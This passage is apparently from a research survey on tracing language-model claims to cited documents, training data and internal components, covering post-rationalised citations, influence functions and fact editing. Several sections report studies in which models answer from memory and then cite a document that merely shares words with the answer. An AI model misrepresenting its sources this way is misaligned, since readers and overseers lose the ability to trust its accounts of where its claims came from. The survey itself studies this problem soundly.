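Neither test can measure reliance, because the passage and the sentence are the same whether the model copied "Kampala" from the entry or remembered it and then cited the entry.

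Abbas and colleagues tried to show this with their edited passages, in which they had usually changed a date. The share of claims that kept the original value, and so came from memory, ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century, presumably because implausible dates were less likely to override what the model had memorized. An entailment check did no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from memory.

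Abbas and colleagues had edited every passage to remove the original value, so a claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. A good entailment check should have caught the contradiction, but the classifier gave these claims higher scores on average than the claims that came from the passages. The experiment shows that entailment classifiers can miss a wrong date and so are unreliable even as tests of support. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by the argument above, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument still holds for ordinary, unedited passages, but it doesn't fit this experiment.

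### Quotation, compression and inference

A citation usually does not indicate how the source supports the sentence, although this determines how much work the reader has to do. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to add this information as it writes. After each sentence the model lists the supporting source sentences and gives each a label:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source sentence or closely paraphrases it.
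- **Compression:** the answer summarises information from one or more source sentences.
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that the source does not state. For example, one sentence might place Uganda's parliament in the capital and another place it in Kampala.

The training data came from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the links and labels, and human annotators and experts checked them. Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that resembled the reference answer and reproduced its links.

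A link counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all matched the reference. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GenProve scored 51, compared with 45 for GLM-4.5, 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18 for GPT-5. When only the document had to match, GenProve scored 92, so it usually finds the right document but has more trouble with the exact sentence and label.

Models did best on quotation and much worse on compression and inference. In a typical error, the model found relevant evidence but mislabeled it. Some of these errors may come from the definitions, since a close paraphrase counts as quotation and a looser one as compression.

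The labels describe a relation between two texts, although Wei and colleagues present them as an account of how the model uses evidence. The annotators assigned the labels to answers that the trained model had not written. A model can label a sentence "inference" when it recalled the conclusion instead of inferring it.

### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues wanted to know how often a model answers from memory and then picks a document that seems to fit, which they call post-rationalisation. They reasoned that irrelevant additions to the documents should not change a citation if the answer stays the same. Their test had three steps:

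1. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to cite its sources, answered questions that people had typed into a search engine. The prompt included five passages from Wikipedia, and the model wrote its own citations.
2. The researchers took a few words that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to a different document.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for those words.

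The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% when the model had originally judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original words did not reappear.

The experiment shows that a few matching words are often enough to get a document cited. It does not support the claim in the paper's abstract, repeated in later papers, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of these rates, which measure how often one model cited a document that had been tampered with. They give no estimate of how many ordinary citations name a document the model did not use. The experiment also does not show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the original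 passage and then chosen a citation by looking for matching words. Command R+ can also cite several documents for the same words, so in some cases it may have added the altered document while keeping the original citation.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

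Citations moved this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text, all much lower than 57%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, including those in which the original words did not reappear, but leaving those out would raise the 14% only to a little over 20%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of model and the citation format.

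They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, running the test without the planted words. This control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. If one counts any citation of these documents, the citation rate is 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had selected documents that the model cited, and 79% to 90% with them. The high rate after planting is therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only citations for the planted words.

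Khan and Bhuyan point out that when a citation moves, the model may just have been following its instructions, because the altered document does contain the words and the prompt told the model to use the documents. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It seems weak in the Ledger case, where the planted words are an unfinished sentence that does not mention the Joker.

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, regardless of which document the agent cited. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often.

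### How a small model decides whether to cite

Matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but these tests cannot show how that happens inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find the components that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cite a document. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with a similar sentence about something else. For example, one question was about the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". They prompted the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

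After the answer, the model either opens a bracket for the citation or ends the sentence. The researchers therefore measured the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop, and copied activations between the two runs to see what changed this difference. They found three stages:

- **Early layers.** The MLP in the first layer adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes it on to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the activation at this one word is enough to restore the citation or break it. The activation seems to record that the country also appears in the document.
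- **Middle layers.** Many attention heads and MLPs each make a modest contribution. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold together before the model cites.
- **Late layers.** Components at the end of the answer combine these signals and raise the bracket above the full stop. The measure cannot show whether a given component promotes the bracket or suppresses the full stop.

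The activation at the answer token was not among the strongest influences on whether the model cited a document. One would expect it to matter a great deal if the model cited the document because the document had supplied the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process may determine whether the model cites a document, based largely on whether the document and the question mention the same thing.

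The evidence for a separate process is suggestive at best. Patching detects only what differs between two runs, so if the model answers "Kampala" in both, the test cannot show whether the citation depends on that word. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not check whether answering and citing share components. The relevant documents both mention Uganda and give the answer, while the others do neither, so either difference could explain the citations. If the model cited a document about the fish of Uganda for the capital, that would be much better evidence that it matches names and ignores the rest.

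The components affect whether the model cites a document. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying the components' output by 1.2 produced the missing citation in over 90% of cases. Weakening a related set of components to 60% of their normal output removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Over the whole dataset, however, strengthening the components slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, so it seems to work partly by making the model more likely to cite in general.

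A harder test used 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. The unmodified model cited all the required documents and no others in 0.1% of cases, and strengthening the same components raised this to 2.4%. The number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to at most 124. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of the bracketed number. Even so, the components found using one-sentence documents clearly do not account for good citation across several documents.

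These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently. For the patching, the researchers also kept only questions that shared one sentence structure and gave clear, opposite results in the two runs.

### Internal signs of a false citation

Activations might also reveal a false citation at the moment the model writes it. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs while two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They computed four scores at the digit that identifies the cited source. The first compares the activation there with those of the document tokens that the attention heads draw on. The second measures how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which models seem to use when they combine information over long texts. The third measures how much the MLPs change the activation, which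 the researchers interpret as the influence of memory. The fourth measures whether the attention heads and the MLPs push the activation in the same direction.

The MLPs made larger changes during correct citations. This counts against the view that false citations occur when the model's memory overrides the documents. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory helps to confirm what the model reads, but this is a guess, because the size of a change does not reveal its content. They also report that attention heads and MLPs agree more during correct citations in the smaller model and less in the larger one, although two of the three classifiers they tried on the larger model showed more agreement there too.

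FACTUM flags false citations better than earlier methods do, but not yet well. The larger model wrote 572 citations, of which 107 were false. The best classifier caught 69% of the false ones, and 33% of the citations it flagged were false. At those rates, it would catch about 74 false citations and wrongly flag about 147 correct ones.

FACTUM uses a model's activations to predict whether a cited document supports a sentence. Its training labels came from another language model, which assessed only support. Detecting whether the model relied on the document would require different labels. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) works towards such a detector by examining whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights.

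Abbas and colleagues compared ten possible signals of reliance, using the labels from their edited passages. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the documents. Given one claim from memory and one from the documents, these signals distinguished them correctly about 79% of the time. ContextCite, which the researchers tested on only one model, did no better than chance. Even the best signals mostly measured what the model knew rather than what it relied on. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of these.

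### Citing the model's own knowledge

In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to cite their own memory when the documents they are given are not enough. The model writes out what it remembers as a reference and adds a confidence score. In one example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document places the signing in the Netherlands, and the model adds the reference "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence of 0.8.

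To produce training examples, the researchers had the model write several short documents about each question and set the confidence to the share that contained the right answer. Four out of five would give 0.8. They then measured whether the scores could be trusted by grouping references with similar confidence:

error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of references in group *k*, *N* is the total, *f*ₖ is the share of the group that is entirely true and *p*ₖ is its average confidence. Suppose a model writes six references with a confidence of 0.9, of which three are true, and four with a confidence of 0.5, of which two are true. The error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

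A low error means that the confidence scores are a good guide to whether the references are true, but not that the model relied on those references. Shen and colleagues also check whether each reference entails the sentence that cites it, but because the model wrote both, passing this check shows only that they are consistent. Readers mainly benefit from knowing that no document backs that part of the answer.

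A citation to a training document would be easier to verify than a passage the model restates from memory. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang et al. trained two small Qwen models to cite such documents without a search system. They gave each document an identifier and trained the models both to reproduce content from a named document and to name the document behind an answer. This improved citation precision by up to 30.2% compared with only attaching an identifier to each document. A reader can open the cited document and check it, but the identifier is still text that the model has learned to write. Finding out whether that document taught the model the claim requires studying the effects of training.

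## Tracing a claim to training documents

If a model answers "Kampala" when asked for the capital of Uganda, with no document in the prompt, the answer comes from its training. A user who asks which training documents are responsible can mean the documents that contain the model's words, those that state the fact, or those that would have changed the answer if the developers had left them out. A true-or-false quiz may contain the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" without asserting it. A directory of Ugandan banks may have made the answer more likely by printing "Kampala, Uganda" after every address, without stating that Kampala is the capital. An encyclopedia entry may state the fact but have made no difference to the answer, because thousands of other pages state it too.

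### Searching for the model's words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's search tool, which highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

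Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking something up works as in a dictionary: open it in the middle, decide which half to keep, and repeat about 40 times. If the exact text is missing, the entry that shares the longest opening with it must stand right next to the place where it would have been. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given token of the answer. The tool then proceeds as follows:

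1. It looks up the text from every token of the answer onwards. It keeps the longest matches that don't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and drops any that lie inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
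3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match. If more than ten contain it, the tool picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards a document for sharing words with the query, especially rare words. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's answer.

On 98 real conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

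Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. When a sentence is common, like the one about Kampala, the ten documents shown are a random sample of all those that contain it. The model may also have learned the fact from a paraphrase, which the search cannot find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in a piece of code is enough to disrupt a match. Each new name split the match into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets.

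Matches may also fall in the less important parts of an answer. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), OLMo-2-32B answered moral questions. Its intermediate reasoning contained 86% of the matching tokens, and its decisions contained about 1%. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

### The influence function

The direct way to find out whether a document affected a model's answer is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Nobody can do this separately for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

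Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Each document has a gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss on that document would rise if the weight increased. The estimate follows in four steps:

1. Suppose training has brought the total loss to its minimum. The gradients of all the documents then add up to zero.
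2. Remove document *z*, whose gradient is *g*(*z*). The remaining gradients add up to −*g*(*z*), so the weights are no longer at the minimum and further training would move them.
3. The distance they move depends on the curvature *H*, a table that gives the change in the total gradient for a small change in each weight. A shift Δ in the weights changes the total gradient by *H*Δ. To get back to zero, *H*Δ must equal *g*(*z*), so Δ = *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).
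4. Let *g*(*q*) be the gradient of whatever one wants to explain, such as the logit of "Kampala" for a particular question. The shift changes that logit by about *g*(*q*) · Δ.

Together these give

influence of removing *z* = *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can be checked by hand. Its logit for "Kampala" is *a* if the text is about Uganda, plus *b* if the text is about a capital city. It trains on four documents, each with a target logit, and its loss is half the squared error. Document A gives the capital of Uganda (target 10), B describes Ugandan coffee (target 3), and C and D give the capitals of Kenya and Rwanda (target 2 each). The best fit is *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, so the logit for the question about Uganda's capital is 8.

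Two documents concern Uganda and three concern a capital, including one that concerns both, so the rows of *H* are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rows of its inverse are (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4). The model's logit for A is 2 too low, which gives A the gradient (−2, −2). Removing A should therefore shift the weights by (−0.8, −0.4) and lower the logit by 1.2. The last column below comes from refitting the model.

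| Document removed | Gradient | Estimate without curvature | Estimate with curvature | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (capital of Uganda) | (−2, −2) | −4 | −1.2 | −3 |
| B (Ugandan coffee) | (2, 0) | +2 | +0.8 | +2 |
| C or D (another capital) | (0, 1) | +1 | +0.2 | +0.33 |

The influence function gets the direction and order right but underestimates the sizes, because removing one of four documents greatly changes the curvature. Its estimate of the ratio between B and C is also closer to the true value of 6 to 1 than the estimate from the version without curvature.

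Now suppose the training set holds 1,000 copies of each document. Removing one copy of A lowers the logit by 0.0012, and the estimate is almost exactly right. Removing all 1,000 copies lowers the logit by 3, as before, but the 1,000 estimates add up to only 1.2. So scores that are accurate for each document can be badly wrong when added up for the group. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models, where documents can also counteract each other.

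### Approximations for real models

For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, leaves *H* out, as in the third column of the table. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer using two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC refines the result with another pass over the data. The method in *TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients, then estimates the curvature from how they vary together.

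The assumption in step 1 also fails for large networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions, so *H* has no usable inverse. Researchers adjust *H* to make it invertible, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), practical calculations can track how the model responds to a small change that keeps it near its current state, rather than the effect of leaving a document out and retraining.

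### TrackStar

Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied such a method to the complete training set of a model with 8 billion weights, which consisted of 365 million web passages. The method of Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, is called TrackStar and treats every passage as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage.
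2. Divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few weights with huge gradients don't dominate.
3. Compress the billions of entries into 65,536 random weighted sums of them.
4. Correct for curvature. The estimate draws partly on the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything they all share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
5. Scale the result to length 1, so that long passages don't win merely because their gradients are large.

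The score of a passage is the dot product of its 65,536 numbers with those of the question. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes, but the developers have to compute them only once. Without steps 4 and 5, only 1.5% of questions had a passage that states the fact among their ten top-ranked passages. Adding step 5 raised this to 39.3%, and adding step 4 as well raised it to 51.5%.

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately on 5,415 facts. To measure support, they used a classifier to judge whether a passage states the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They call this change the tail-patch score.

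| Method | Questions with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (search by words) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (search by meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Passages that state a fact often influence the model less than passages that don't. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. Many influential passages shared only a name with the question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the name. Other passages supported the answer indirectly, such as one that gave Amsterdam as a Dutch speaker's birthplace. Some were unrelated to the fact,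 such as a podcast about comics that was the top result for Cadillac's origin in Detroit.

The gap between support and influence may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the tail-patch score measures what a passage would add to the finished model. If the model learned about Kampala from a page early in training, training on that page again may add nothing. The score also favours TrackStar, since the effect of one small training step is roughly a dot product of gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often as models grew larger and were trained for longer.

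### MAGIC and the random seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both the assumption of a minimum and the inversion of *H*. They give every training document an importance *w*, which is 1 if the document counts normally and 0 if it is absent, and treat the whole training run as one long formula that turns these numbers into a final model. The formula has a derivative with respect to each *w*, and they use it to predict the output *f* after any change to the data:

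*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σ (*w*ᵢ − 1) × ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ.

To find the derivatives, MAGIC goes through the training run backwards. At each step, it calculates how giving each document in that batch slightly more importance would have changed the weights, and how that change would have carried through to the end of training. The technique in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made this practical for long runs and works for models with up to 2 billion weights.

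Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by repeatedly removing a different random 1% of the training data and retraining. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Accuracy falls when more data is removed, because the formula is a straight-line approximation around the full training set.

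Tracing one question takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation per question by tracing mixtures of questions. On a language model with 92 million weights, tracing 500 questions separately gave a correlation of 0.995. Tracing mixtures of the same questions gave 0.39 with 50 backward passes and 0.55 with 100. They also traced only fine-tuning, on 2,048 training examples, so the method is far from covering the pretraining of a large model. It also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data don't have erratic effects, and many standard procedures have to be modified first.

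MAGIC's accuracy depends on holding all the randomness in training fixed, including the order of the documents. A number called the seed controls this randomness, and changing it gives a different model from the same data and possibly a different list of influential documents. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 Wikipedia passages written by animal-welfare advocates and 118 random ones, in five different orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocates' passages in every run. But the individual passages varied, and the most consistent one that they describe made the top ten in four of the five runs. MAGIC's predictions matched retraining perfectly within each run, so that check did not reveal the variation between runs.

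The authors are advocates, and the random passages are a weak comparison because any text about animal welfare would probably have outperformed them. Neither point affects the result on seeds. *f-INE* (2025) likewise found that reshuffling the training data changed the scores from influence functions and TRAK.

Which seed to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a particular model outputs "Kampala" needs the seed of that model's training run. Someone who wants to know what models tend to learn from the data should average over many runs, or compare all the outcomes, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Comparing all the outcomes can reveal effects that don't show up in the average. Suppose that five runs with a document all give "Kampala" a probability of 90%, while without it four runs give 100% and one gives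 50%. The average is 90% either way, but the document made the probability vary less between runs.

### Removing the fact and training again

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained on the full data answers a question correctly, the removed sentences presumably taught it the answer, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

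The methods did well on some grammatical patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although many of the others were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself". Facts were hard to trace, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. This fell to 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which rank highly because scaling gradients to equal length gives a single name more weight in a short text.

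Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covers reasonably well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

That is a net loss of about 100 facts, but the paper counts 261 that only the full model answered correctly, so there must be about 160 others that only the reduced model answered correctly. The paper attributes such gains to removing competing answers. Without "Warsaw", for example, the model may be more likely to choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. But the researchers trained each version only once, with the text in a different order, so chance may explain many of the changes in both directions. If so, some of the 261 facts never depended on the missing sentences, and even a perfect method could not have traced them to those sentences.

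### Inventing the fact

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts so that they would know which training documents the model had learned them from. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant value, then asked for the value in a format that the documents never used. They varied the number of documents per function and sometimes added distractors, which imitated the question's format but described irrelevant functions.

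TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had one document, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each function had 50. The share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names appear in few other documents.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document reveal the function's value, and the average over the whole document drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, then

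gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss,

where the log-odds loss is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. These are often the tokens that state the fact, since the model has learned it. Switching to the log-odds loss and scoring each document by its ten best tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

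The new loss also helped in a removal test on real facts that a model had learned during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, combining the log-odds loss with the selection of ten tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting tokens made little difference on its own in this test, so its benefit may depend on the kind of document.

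Matlin and colleagues describe a similar problem with toxic language. In an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Suppressing small groups of influential tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. Much of the influence came from short passages in otherwise harmless documents.

### Working backwards from the output

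Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make a generated sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank the training passages by the difference in loss between the two copies. This could work because exchanging *q* and *z* in the influence formula leaves the result unchanged, so if training on a passage affects the output, training on the output should affect the loss on that passage.

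The method, called DABGO, needs two full passes over the training data for each output, so it was tested on small GPT-2 models. On Wikipedia abstracts, one training step on DABGO's top ten passages changed the probability of the generated sentence by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25's passages and 9% for TrackStar's, which did no better than ten random passages. Removing passages and retraining the model also favoured DABGO, but this test covered only four generated texts.

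### Why the tests disagree

TrackStar beat BM25 on influence in Chang and colleagues' experiments but lost badly in those of Berdoz and colleagues. Chang and colleagues traced an 8-billion-weight model's answers to short factual questions, while Berdoz and colleagues traced whole sentences from a small model. A whole sentence shares many words with its sources, which helps BM25. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that depends on the questions, and they counted falls in probability as well as rises. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and neither study separates their effects.

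In *Under the Influence*, TrackStar was the best method for facts, and BM25 did worse. In the standard tests of Yu and colleagues, BM25 did well, but TrackStar found less than 35% of the documents about invented functions. The ranking method fairly clearly explains BM25's weaker result on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much better they matched the correct statement than a false one, such as "Paris is in France" against "Paris is in Germany". These statements differ only in the country, so BM25, which searches by words, returned sentences about France whether or not they mentioned Paris. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

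The tests also define success differently. Yu and colleagues expect a method to find all 50 documents about a function, because the model could not have learned the function from anything else. The model needed the 50 as a group, but removing any one of them might change nothing, so a method that scores each close to zero could be correctly describing the effect of single removals.

Removing documents and retraining the model comes closest to settling such disputes, though it has limits. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. Because losing any data can hurt a model, a fair test also needs a comparison with removing the same number of random documents, as in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*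 (2026). Retraining also takes a lot of compute. The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Attribution methods disagree widely, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a document's influence. A record that lists influential documents should therefore name the method used and report any others that the investigators tried.

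### Facts with no short list of sources

There may be no list of five or ten documents that taught the model a common fact like the one about Kampala, though users would probably like one. If 3,000 documents state the fact, removing the ten with the highest scores leaves 2,990, and the answer stays the same. Each document's effect is then so small that the choice of seed or an error in the curvature can reorder the ranking. Pages that never state the fact may also matter, as the experiment with missing sentences suggests, because a model that has seen "Kampala" and "Uganda" often enough can guess the answer.

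Tracing such a claim to a group of documents is more useful than tracing it to individual ones. A developer could report how many training documents mention Uganda and Kampala together, show a few labelled as examples, and estimate the effect of removing them all. Testing that estimate requires retraining a model once, perhaps a smaller one, instead of thousands of times. A short list makes more sense for a rare fact that occurs in three documents, where the result of removing all three is easy to interpret.

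### When the training data are closed

Most companies that sell access to language models don't publish their training data. They could still run a tool like OLMoTrace themselves and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust the companies. The same is true of models trained to name their sources and models that come with a search for similar training text, such as Steerling-8B.

If a company releases a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can still score documents they choose themselves. Brazilek and colleagues scored 72 sections of Wikipedia using Llama 3.1 8B. Passages by animal-welfare advocates took 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions about the same companies, where chance would give 50%. The scores show which passages have gradients similar to the question's, but not whether the model trained on those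 passages, because a paraphrase written after training could score just as highly.

Researchers who can see only the text of a model's answers can show that it gives an answer without any document in the prompt, and they can find public pages that state the fact. In a record for the Kampala claim, they could then write that the model answered "Kampala" in 29 of 30 runs without documents, that the answer matches a named encyclopedia, and that the training documents behind it are unknown.

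## Tracing the internal steps that produce a claim

Most users will never learn which documents taught a model that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, but researchers who have the model's weights can study what happens between reading "Uganda" and writing "Kampala". Researchers first looked for where a model stores a fact. With newer methods, they diagram the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer.

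### The search for stored facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses the same prompt for the clean and corrupted runs. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. They then restore one activation from the clean run and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

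In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt.

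They tested this idea by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights *W* of one MLP as a lookup table. The table turns a key *k*, which identifies the subject, into a value *Wk*, which holds the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a value *v* that makes the model write "Paris". It then changes the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u* · *k*).

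Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v* for almost any list *u*. ROME calculates *u* from the keys of ordinary text so that the edit disturbs other subjects as little as possible. On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a successful edit shows that the edited layer had held the fact. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each one at several layers. If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should work best where tracing finds it. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this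 only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success cannot show which layer the fact was in. All layers add to the same running total, so a change in one layer can probably outweigh an answer that comes from another.

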